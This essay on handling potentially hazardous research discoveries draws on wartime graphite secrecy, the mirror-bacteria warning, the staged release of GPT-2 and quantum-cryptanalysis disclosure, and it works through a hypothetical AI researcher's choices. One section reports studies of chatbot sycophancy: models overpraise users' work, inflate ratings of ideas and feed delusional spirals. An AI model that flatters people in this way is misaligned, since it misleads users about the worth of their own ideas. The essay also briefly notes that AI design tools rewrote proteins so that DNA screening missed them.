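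In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon would make a suitable moderator, and they withheld the result. Historians have argued about this secret more than any other. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested German graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never built a working reactor. In the usual account, Bothe made a mistake he would have caught if he had seen Fermi's number. Halban and another of Joliot's colleagues, by then in Britain, had also overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbs, but they could check their work against Fermi's.

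Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that both sides had used the wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Pure carbon has a neutron absorption of about 3.2 millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron. The recalculated figures were 4.1 to 5.5 for the American samples and 7.7 for Bothe's graphite, which absorbed more because it contained much more boron. American manufacturers used exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that German graphite was impractical and that giving it up was rational.

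That makes the silence less important than in the usual story, though perhaps still of some value. Bothe blamed the carbon itself because an earlier analysis of graphite had detected no boron. He would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth looking for. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later, but Bothe apparently never received the result directly. Publication might have saved the Germans some months of confusion, but they would still have needed better coke to make purer graphite.

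Outsiders also noticed the silence. During the war, TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A whole field might leave such a gap when it stops publishing, but a lone discoverer who keeps quiet does not.

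### The warning about mirror life

A more recent group consulted in private for almost three years before publishing about mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

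In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the group included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. The danger of mirror bacteria was already public. Chemists had pointed it out briefly in response to the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and *Wired* magazine had mentioned it in 2010, but few people in the field took it seriously.

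Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, the gene-drive researcher, to study biological risks including this one. As his worry grew, he looked for people with expertise he lacked. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman was troubled, and took the question to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, hoping one of them would find a flaw. He told Ornes, "Something about it was new to every person."

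Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and a larger group that tried to show that mirror life would not be catastrophic. One member, Kate Adamala, had shared a grant to explore how to make mirror life. In late 2023 and early 2024 this work became a formal investigation, in which experts were asked to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. In early 2024 Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who had attended the 2019 meeting. Glass at first thought the danger could not be real, but came to fear that his own work was leading towards it.

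In the second half of 2024 the group wrote up its findings and briefed officials in the White House, the US defence and intelligence agencies, Britain, Singapore and the United Nations. The group reached the Chinese government indirectly. In December, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that some signatories had spent years working towards the technology.

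Ornes mentions no leak in the 34 months between the dinner and the publication. If each of 38 people had a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would is 14 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 68 percent. Their apparent success is therefore some evidence that people can be more reliable than Conjecture's middle figure. The evidence is weak because many of the 38 joined late, and a private remark to a colleague would probably have gone unnoticed.

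They also had little reason to leak. They were mainly sharing a warning, and anyone who believed it would want to avoid mirror life. An idea that makes AI training cheaper, by contrast, is valuable to the person who hears it, whether or not they think it dangerous. Mirror bacteria had no obvious commercial use that other methods could not serve, so Adamala and Glass gave up a scientific ambition but not a profitable industry. Both were among the people best able to build mirror bacteria, and both ended up opposing the work. In AI, people in that position can decide to build instead, as the founding of Mechanize shows.

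### Why they went public

The technical report acknowledges that publication draws attention to a destructive possibility and is not always the best way to reduce a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. The first is that well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror bacteria and would probably create them if nobody objected. A few advisers could keep their own laboratories from helping, but they could not warn researchers and funders they had never met.

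The other reason was timing. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take a large team, years of work and a budget like the Human Genome Project's. Those who published the warning thought that a reckless group could do little with it while the task was so hard, whereas respectable scientists and funders could still decline to develop the missing parts. Waiting would have made the same disclosure more dangerous. Not everyone was so confident that the difficulty would stop a reckless group. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church as saying that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

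Ornes reports that UNESCO has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Sloan Foundation and other major funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.

Governments have been slower to act. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that they had not yet set out policy responses, and that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the problem. A companion study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), argues against returning to secrecy. Secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are available around the world, and it might lead rival countries to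 suspect each other of developing a weapon.

Some scientists still reject the warning or its implications. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well. He was also unconvinced by an alarm so far ahead of the technology. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules in China, thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature and might deprive medicine of useful drugs. Zhu's objection would have been useful before publication too, and the public debate has let critics outside the original circle test the argument.

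### What leaves no record

Historians know about Szilard's telegrams because the war ended and the participants kept their papers, and about Esvelt's dinner because his group decided to publish. Dropped ideas and quiet leaks leave no such record. If an adviser mentions an idea over lunch and the listener's laboratory tries it a year later, the adviser may never find out, and the discoverer will probably assume that the laboratory thought of it independently.

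Famous cases therefore cannot supply the percentage needed for Conjecture's calculation, and it is unclear whether they make advisers look better or worse than they are. Ordinary consultations would be more informative, and an anonymous survey could cover them. Researchers could report how often a colleague had told them an unpublished idea in confidence, how many people they had then told, and whether they had ever used the idea themselves. People forget and understate their own leaks, so the answers would give at best a lower limit on how often ideas spread this way. Even that would help a discoverer choose between one adviser and three, since the better choice in the table changes somewhere between 95 and 99 percent.

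## Whom to ask and what to tell them

Until somebody runs that survey, discoverers have to judge advisers by their jobs and habits. Discoverers can limit the damage from a bad choice by controlling how much they tell each adviser.

The main example in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* is an independent researcher, whom we can call Dana, with a training trick and nobody to confide in. Her situation is a good test case because it is so awkward. Dana studies how AI models handle inputs unlike their training data, and her trick makes a model with 2 billion parameters learn extremely fast on her workstation. The model predicts text better than text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2022. (The original GPT-3 was nearly ninety times the size of Dana's model.) It also scores well on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the trick may be useful for safety.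 The essay acknowledges that the premise is exaggerated and that real cases would probably be much less alarming.

### The possible advisers

Nobody has measured most of what matters here, so these are rough judgments.

| Adviser | Knowledge of the field | Discretion | Incentive to use the idea | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend nearer the field | Patchy | The discoverer knows it from experience | Usually small | Very high |
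| A senior safety researcher | Good on safety, uneven on training methods | Fairly good, with a reputation to protect | Small to moderate | Modest |
| A mentor or funder | Broad but seldom deep | Good, since they often see unpublished plans | Small | Fairly high |
| An AI company's safety staff | The best, including unpublished work | Divided between discoverer and employer | Large, through the employer | Modest |
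| A government AI institute | Good on testing models | Strict rules, but emails become official records | Small commercially, larger for national advantage | Low |
| An intermediary | Depends on the experts it finds | High | Depends on the experts | High, if the case qualifies |
| An AI model | Wide, but mostly limited to published work | Depends on the account and settings | Large for the company that runs it | Certain |

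Dana most wants to know whether an AI company has already tried her trick. A safety researcher there may know, but confidentiality rules probably forbid telling her. If the trick is new, the researcher has to keep it from colleagues who could use it immediately. Since OpenAI's dismissals in October, careful employees may prefer to avoid that conversation. According to the essay, companies may also regard employees who read outsiders' confidential research as legally "tainted", presumably because an outsider could later accuse the company of using the research.

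A government institute mainly tests companies' models, so a training technique sent in by a stranger may not reach anyone whose job is to consider it. In many countries, people can also request government emails, though a security exemption might cover an email describing the idea.

Funders and mentors regularly read unpublished plans. They may not know the technical area well, but they can refer Dana to somebody who does and vouch for her. But if she hopes for a grant from the funder she consults, she has a reason to make the result sound better than it is.

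Krueger chose a friend. A friend who cannot judge the idea may still catch a mistake or introduce the discoverer to someone with more expertise. Third Opinion would not take Dana's case because it serves employees with concerns about their own companies, but she can copy its method of turning a confidential question into a general one.

Dana should probably start with one senior safety researcher who has trained models but does not work for a company that sells them. An introduction from a friend or funder would improve her chance of a reply.

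### Asking an AI model

If Dana made her discovery now, she would probably ask a chatbot before asking a person. Krueger considered asking Claude and obeying it. A chatbot always answers, but the conversation usually goes to a company that builds AI systems and would benefit greatly from a faster way to train them.

The company's use of the conversation depends on the account. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Authorised staff and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or improve models, and OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

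Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives a similar warning. Human reviewers read some Gemini conversations, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them. It keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, though reviewers may still see them for safety reasons. When users who have turned off the "Keep Activity" setting send feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats.

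Anthropic trains on Claude conversations if the user allows it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that enforce its rules, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. By default, its employees cannot read conversations, except for feedback that users choose to share and to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, according to *Updates to our consumer terms*. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, but if its safety classifiers flag one, it may still use that chat in safety research, according to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

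Business customers can get stronger terms. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic now lets eligible companies use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, and that OpenAI announced a similar system a month earlier. A lone researcher is unlikely to qualify, but Dana could pay for OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use, where OpenAI does not train on content by default.

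ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, so an engineer is unlikely to come across Dana's method. Still, she has no reason to accept even a small risk for a question she could ask without describing it. If she does need to describe it, she can download a model and run it on her own computer, so the conversation stays there. The best downloadable models are far too large for a workstation, but a smaller one can still spot some mistakes.

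Privacy settings don't improve an AI model's advice. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared how scientists and three AI models rated research ideas on the same scale. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated ideas from AI as more novel than ideas from people. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores of the best three AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

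A good AI judge may agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other. That is a modest standard, since expert reviewers' ratings of untested ideas have hardly predicted how well the ideas worked. The test of AI judges also used proposals generated by AI systems, so it did not measure whether the judges would score an idea more favorably to please a hopeful author.

Chatbots tend to flatter people who present their own work. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) measured how often models gave more praise than a person's contribution and expected ability deserved. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.1 percent of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12 percent. Claude's rate was 0.3 percent on chemistry questions but 41.9 percent on moral reasoning. Claude also found something "genuinely interesting" in the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Krueger's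 untested idea about humanlike behaviour is probably closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong, and found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that they had described an "architectural shift" that could become intellectual property worth billions. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but anyone who suspects that their idea is world-changing should recognise this kind of flattery.

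A chatbot's advice can still be useful when it flatters the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investments and public policy, with or without a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave about five arguments for the user's initial leaning for every three against it. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although most of the experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the chatbot and allow for its bias. The effect was smaller with a more biased version, and with the ordinary version when users had little experience of AI.

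Dana should therefore ask an AI model questions with checkable answers, such as whether her comparison contains a statistical mistake, without telling it what she hopes to hear. Flattery is most likely on questions like whether the result is important and whether to publish it. Nothing in this evidence supports Krueger's option of obeying Claude.

### Before writing to anyone

A hazardous idea that turns out not to work needs no protection, so the easiest first step is to check the result. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* points out that many more people have wrongly believed they made such a breakthrough than have made one, and it advises checking even a result one is confident about. Dana's result depends on comparing two models' perplexity, a measure of their prediction error, and such comparisons are easy to get wrong.

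Perplexity is based on the average error per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 600 in the usual units. If the first divides the passage into 200 tokens, its average error is 3 and its perplexity is e³, or about 20. If the second divides it into 250 tokens, its average error is 2.4 and its perplexity is about 11. The second model looks nearly twice as good although its predictions are no better. Dana can avoid this by dividing each model's total error by the number of characters instead of tokens.

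She should also make sure that the test passages were not in her training data. Even then, text-davinci-002 is a poor baseline, because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, which tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size that she trains on the same data without the trick.

Dana needs to check the safety scores differently, because more capable models often do better on such tests. She can download an ordinary model with about the same prediction error as hers and give it the same tests. If that model is just as helpful and honest, her trick probably makes training more efficient without particularly improving safety.

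If the result survives, she should search the literature without posting a question, since a public question could draw attention to the idea before she knows whether it is new. As Millidge found, a search often answers this, and it takes an evening or two. She can look up the effect and each part of the method separately, in general terms, and then read the papers that cite the closest match.

Visible alarm can do more harm than an ordinary question. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Bakerlee and Alexanian, describes a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

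Next, Dana can rate the idea on the three scales from the discussion of Kosoy's post.

| Scale | Levels, from least to most hazardous | Dana's trick |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a missing ingredient of transformative AI | Relevant but clearly insufficient; might be sufficient; plausibly a full solution | Might be sufficient, if cheap training is a missing ingredient |
| Concreteness | Abstract idea; impractical method; practical method | Practical method |
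| Originality | Combines ideas from the field; improves on one; applies an idea from outside; comes out of the blue | Unclear until she has searched |

Dana can use the ratings to decide how carefully to ask, but not whether to publish, because they leave out the benefit to safety. Someone whose idea is near the bottom of all three scales can usually discuss it openly. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly advise biologists not to panic over a project with no more potential for misuse than a typical thesis. Dana's method is practical and has a large effect, so she should be more careful.

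Before she contacts anyone, she should also write down what would make her stop. Otherwise, she may keep asking until somebody approves, or take any encouraging remark as permission to build a larger model. Her list might be:

- If the gain disappears in a fair comparison, she drops the idea and has nothing to hide.
- If an earlier paper describes the same trick, she stops treating it as a secret, but does not advertise it until she has thought about the attention this would bring.
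- If an adviser expects the gain to hold in large models and sees no particular use for safety, she stops training and keeps the method private.
- If the first adviser cannot tell, she asks one more person and then decides.

### The first message

A practice from biosecurity is useful for AI ideas too. Bakerlee, who worked on biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, invited people to contact him about hazardous information, anonymously if they liked, but asked them to leave potentially sensitive details out of the first message. If the details turned out to matter, he could arrange a phone call or another secure way to talk.

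This protects the discoverer, because a stranger who opens an email has not promised secrecy and may be the wrong person to ask. It also lets the recipient refuse before learning the idea. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that it is hard to judge who is trustworthy even within a small, careful group. One of their examples is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed the agency's vetting and spied for the Soviet Union.

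The analogy with AI is limited. Someone worried about a new pathogen can often get useful advice without giving the biological details, because many defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work against a wide range of pathogens. In Dana's case, safety researchers may need the method itself. She will probably have to describe it to someone eventually, but she can wait until they need it to answer her question.

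Her first message might read:

> I am an independent researcher working on how language models handle unfamiliar inputs. I have a result that seems to make training a small model much cheaper, perhaps by a factor of ten, and it may also be useful for safety. I have compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same data and have not found an earlier paper on it, but I could be wrong that it works or that it is new. Would you be willing to advise me in confidence on whether to take it further? I would ask you not to share it or use it in your own work without checking with me first. I have deliberately left out the method. Twenty minutes would be enough to start with. If you would rather not, could you suggest someone else?

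Dana gives the type of result and the size of the effect because an adviser needs both to decide whether to spend time on it. Secrecy might be called for if the saving is 90 percent, but hardly if it is 2 percent. She leaves out the comparison with text-davinci-002, which is dramatic but not very informative. She mentions her checks because they help to distinguish her from people who are relying only on what a chatbot told them.

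The researcher will probably send a short, sceptical reply, agreeing to keep the conversation private and asking Dana not to send the method yet. The researcher would then ask whether both models divided the text in the same way, whether Dana spent as much effort adjusting the ordinary model's settings as she spent on her own model's, and whether the saving shrinks as the model grows.

Dana can answer all this without describing the trick. If nine out of ten such results fail at this stage, she will have to reveal the method only one time in ten. If she adjusts the ordinary model properly and her tenfold saving falls to 10 percent, her first condition more or less applies, and she can write up a modest result without further advice.

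If the saving does hold up, the adviser needs to know more, because nobody can say whether a trick is new without hearing what it is. A commenter in *How to navigate potential infohazards* suggested starting with very vague questions and becoming more specific only if no expert raises an alarm. Dana could first say whether she changed the data, the design of the network or the training procedure. That may be enough for an adviser who knows little about the area to recommend somebody else before she has revealed much.

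If the adviser is the right person, Dana should first agree with them on who else may know, how long the agreement lasts, whether either of them will keep notes, and whether the adviser must ask before consulting a colleague. Then she can describe the method over the phone or on an encrypted call. If the adviser has never seen it, expects it to work in large models and sees no special benefit for safety, her third condition applies, so she stops training and keeps the method to herself.

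### What the adviser owes

The adviser may think the danger is imaginary and see no harm in mentioning the idea to others. Researchers disagree so much about AI risk that what alarms one often seems trivial or absurd to another. In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis proposed that advisers keep quiet about anything the discoverer considers too dangerous to spread, even if they disagree. Somebody's view of the risk is roughly correct, but nobody can be sure whose, so if everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, some truly dangerous ideas will get out. To prevent that without such a rule, people would have to confide only in those who already agree with them.

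Such a rule needs a limit. Otherwise, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning birds by telling you that they are an exfohazard. Ruthenis exempted anyone who already knew the idea or later discovered it through their own research.

One commenter still thought the policy was terrible, and asked whether everyone Alice had told about her research would have to defer to Bob, an unrelated person who considered it dangerous. Ruthenis confirmed that only the worries of the person who shares the idea count. A commenter then restated the rule with a time limit. Someone who hears an idea from a person who considers it exfohazardous must not tell anyone until the date they would have learned it anyway. If Dana's adviser would have discovered the same trick in March, the obligation ends in March.

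That answers the objection about Bob, but Dana still has a veto over what her adviser can say, and a stranger could try to impose one by sending an idea nobody asked for. This is a good reason to get an adviser's agreement before sending the idea. An adviser who agrees to the terms has chosen to give Dana the veto, but someone who merely opens an unwelcome email could fairly refuse to be bound by one.

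Another commenter thought the rule was just good manners about secrets. Ruthenis agreed in general, but thought a listener who doesn't believe an idea is hazardous may feel free to ignore a request for silence. People understand that a personal secret belongs to the person who tells it, whereas a warning about a hazard sounds like a claim about the world.

The time limit is hard to apply because nobody can know for certain when they would have discovered something. Ruthenis worried that an adviser might gradually work out an idea they had already heard and honestly believe they had discovered it independently. An adviser who works on similar problems could make a dated note of their own ideas before the call, which would later help both sides tell which ideas the adviser already had. The rule also covers only telling others, and Ruthenis acknowledged that an adviser could follow it and still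 use the idea to speed up their own AI research. Dana's message therefore asks separately about using the idea.

Advisers can also keep discoverers from saying too much. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend that discussion groups agree in advance that anyone may interrupt when the talk turns to hazardous details. A good adviser will stop Dana if she starts explaining her method before they have settled the terms.

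### If nobody answers

Dana may get no reply even if her message is careful, because it resembles many others that experts receive, and some experts no longer answer strangers who make large claims. One person who had developed a theory with an AI's help wrote to several experts, got no answer, and guessed that they were swamped with similar-looking nonsense.

If nobody replies, Dana should not keep adding details to get attention. It is safer to send the same message to more people, because it doesn't contain the method. If each recipient has a 30 percent chance of replying, five messages give her an 83 percent chance of at least one reply, and she can still describe the method to only one person. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* encourages newcomers to let busy people decide for themselves whether they have time to reply. Some biosecurity experts say they would much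 rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real hazard spread because somebody was too nervous to contact them. In AI, a commenter on Kosoy's post suggested a public list of trusted people willing to advise in confidence, which would have saved Dana much of this effort.

If she still gets no reply, she has learned nothing about the idea and has to rely on her own checks and ratings. A discoverer whose idea rates low on all three scales can reasonably post it. Dana's rates higher, so she should keep the method private for now and try again once she has met more people in the field. The essay's author dropped several lines of research because they were questionable and not yet well known.

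Researchers who get no reply from experts may also be tempted to run more tests alone. Some testing is worthwhile, since a fair comparison may show there is nothing to worry about. But a successful test makes the idea more hazardous, and each larger model is more capable than the last. Kosoy wanted researchers to have several levels of precaution for new algorithms, based on how powerful the algorithms might be. The precautions could include restricting the data or environments used in tests, limiting computing power, and deciding whom to consult.

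For Dana, this could mean repeating her result once, training one ordinary model for comparison, and setting a limit on computing time before she starts. She should also be careful about having an AI agent write the code, as many researchers now do, because she would have to describe the trick to it, and Anthropic's rules on training and retention cover coding sessions as well as chats. She can write the sensitive part by hand or use a model that runs on her own machine. She should not train a larger model until at least one other person has agreed that the answer is worth having.

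## Ways of releasing a result after advice

If the adviser concludes that Dana's trick would help safety research after all, they still have to decide who should see it and how much to share. Dana could start by showing it to a few readers, or she could publish her results and withhold the method.

### Choosing the readers

Hobbhahn and Chan ranked four kinds of publication by effort and size of readership.

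| Venue | Who reads it | What the author gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private document | A few trusted people, seldom newcomers | Informed criticism | A reader forwards it |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Many people who care about alignment | Public comments and a dated record | The post goes viral |
| arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review | Academics and engineers | Recognition as academic research | Most readers have no interest in safety |
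| A major conference | The largest and most mixed audience | Reputation | The same, on a larger scale |

Dana can share the result more widely later, but she can't undo a release, so it makes sense to start with a small audience. A wider release also changes the mix of readers. As an invented example, suppose ten people read a private document and nine of them work on alignment, while 2,000 people read a conference paper and 100 of them do. The paper reaches about 11 times as many alignment researchers and 1,900 times as many other people.

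The private document is only useful if the sender knows who should receive it. Dana's adviser could forward it for her, which is another reason to look for an adviser with good contacts. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's piece wanted the field to agree on vetting and confidentiality early, even if only on an honour basis, because working out the rules after a major discovery would waste valuable time.

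The venue only partly determines who reads a result. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, spread among academics because a Twitter thread about it went viral.

An author can also publish a result but try to limit its readership. One respondent to Kosoy suggested publishing a possibly hazardous result as usual but not promoting it, reasoning that the chance of someone developing the dangerous version grows with the number of people working on the topic. If only a few people work on it, the author can get to know them all and may hear about trouble early.

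Another respondent doubted that obscure papers do much good. A paper with five citations probably got most of them from people who already knew the author, so writing to those people directly would bring the same feedback with less exposure. Quiet publication still lets a stranger working on a relevant problem find the paper, but that stranger may be someone like Byrnes's rocket builder.

A well-known author could use a pseudonym, and an organisation could leave the paper off its list of publications. The objection in Kosoy's discussion was that a new method for comparing writing styles might one day unmask many pseudonyms at once, and people would then be especially interested in what those authors had tried to hide. Dana would gain little from a pseudonym because nobody knows her name. She would lose the credit, and everyone she had consulted would still recognise the method.

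### Claiming priority without publishing

Dana may be reluctant to wait in case somebody else publishes first. Scientists have had this worry for centuries. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force").

The modern version is a hash commitment. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to work back from the string to the file. Dana would proceed as follows:

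1. She writes up the method and results in a file that includes her name.
2. She adds a long random number to the file and stores an exact copy safely.
3. She computes the file's hash.
4. She posts the 64 characters on a public site that records the date and doesn't let her change the post.
5. When she is ready, she publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file held only a sentence, a rival could hash a million likely sentences in about a second and look for a match. A 128-bit random number multiplies the guesses needed by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

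Dana can't easily cheat either. She would need two different files with the same hash, so that she could decide later which to reveal. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and finding any matching pair takes roughly the square root of that number of attempts, which is again 2¹²⁸.

The commitment proves that the file existed on a certain date, but not that the result is correct or that Dana was the first to think of it. She could also post the hashes of ten contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that came true, so a sceptic should ask how many she posted. She may still lose most of the credit, since colleagues tend to give it to whoever published something they could use.

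A posted hash establishes the date of a result, as Szilard's friends wanted journals to do for fission papers, without needing a journal's cooperation. Posting one takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the result, provided that Dana doesn't hint at what it contains. But nobody can learn from a hash or criticise it.

### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It released a 355 million version in May, a 774 million version in August, and the 1.5 billion version in November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse, and outside researchers studied how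 convincing the text was.

In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later headed Conjecture, announced that he had made his own copy of OpenAI's model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he wanted researchers to have a habit of caution before somebody built something really dangerous. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI was therefore no longer the only source of such a model when it said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

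This was the unilateralist's curse in practice. Leahy asked for advice and held back, and it made a difference of about two months.

Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others welcomed the staged release as a rehearsal for more powerful models. It was a useful rehearsal, but it isn't evidence that staging prevents harm, because the full model did little visible harm once anyone could download it.

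GPT-2 was also easy to release in stages because it came in several sizes, so OpenAI could watch what people did with a small one before releasing the next. The company held back the trained models but published the method, which is why two students could reproduce the work. Dana can't release her trick by model size, because once she explains how it works on a small model, any reader can try it on a large one. She could release it by level of detail instead, first announcing the saving, then describing the general approach, and only later publishing code. Google's quantum researchers faced the question in 2026 of whether such an announcement is as harmless as it looks.

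### Restricted access to protein designs

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous genes. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein's sequence so that the software no longer recognized it. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, describes how Wittmann and colleagues tested the problem with four DNA synthesis companies and developed patches. They published the work in *Science* in 2025 and showed that updated software can flag proteins of concern even after such changes.

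The group disclosed the weakness after working on a repair, but a full account would still have helped anyone trying to get past the patches. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some people advised publishing with full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while some advised restraint.

Microsoft therefore put the sensitive data and methods under tiered access, with tiers based on how hazardous the material is. It runs the system with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for lifting restrictions if the danger fades, and for another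 organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

Having a committee choose who may read the material takes the decision away from the authors, who might favour their friends or lose interest. But somebody has to fund and staff the system for as long as the material is dangerous, and one approved reader can still leak everything. If the committee asks where applicants work, it may also turn away an outsider who would find a mistake.

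Restricting access can only protect details. Anyone can read in *Science* that AI-designed proteins can get past screening, so in Bostrom's terms the restrictions cover the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Dana could put her code under similar restrictions if an equivalent of IBBIS existed for AI training methods, but her readers might need only a paragraph of explanation to write the code themselves.

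### A proof without the method

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody has built one. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google found a way to reduce the resources needed for such an attack about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time people objected because some companies might not replace their encryption before such computers are built.

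Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) compromised in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They published an estimate of the resources needed for a quantum attack on these currencies but withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations that the quantum computer would carry out. They estimated that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. They wanted people to know how little time they might have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Google had also consulted the US government, as Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

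A bare number might have looked like scaremongering, so the team added a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people verify a statement without learning the secret behind it:

1. The team wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations.
2. They published the circuit's SHA-256 hash, which committed them to one particular circuit.
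3. They generated the random inputs from the circuit itself, so that they couldn't pick easy ones.
4. They ran the program inside software that produces a short mathematical proof that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

The circuit performs only the step of the attack that needs the most computing resources, but the resources needed for the rest can be calculated from it. The attack still works if the circuit makes occasional errors, and the tests rule out frequent ones. A circuit that was wrong on 1 percent of inputs would pass all 9,000 tests with a probability of 0.99⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

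This assumes that the program has no bugs, but it had several. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used them to forge a proof that Google's original software accepted. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a fake circuit that appeared to need none of the most resource-intensive operations, whereas Google's needed millions. Google fixed the bugs, and they had not affected its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs don't remove the need for trust, because people must trust the software instead of the scientists.

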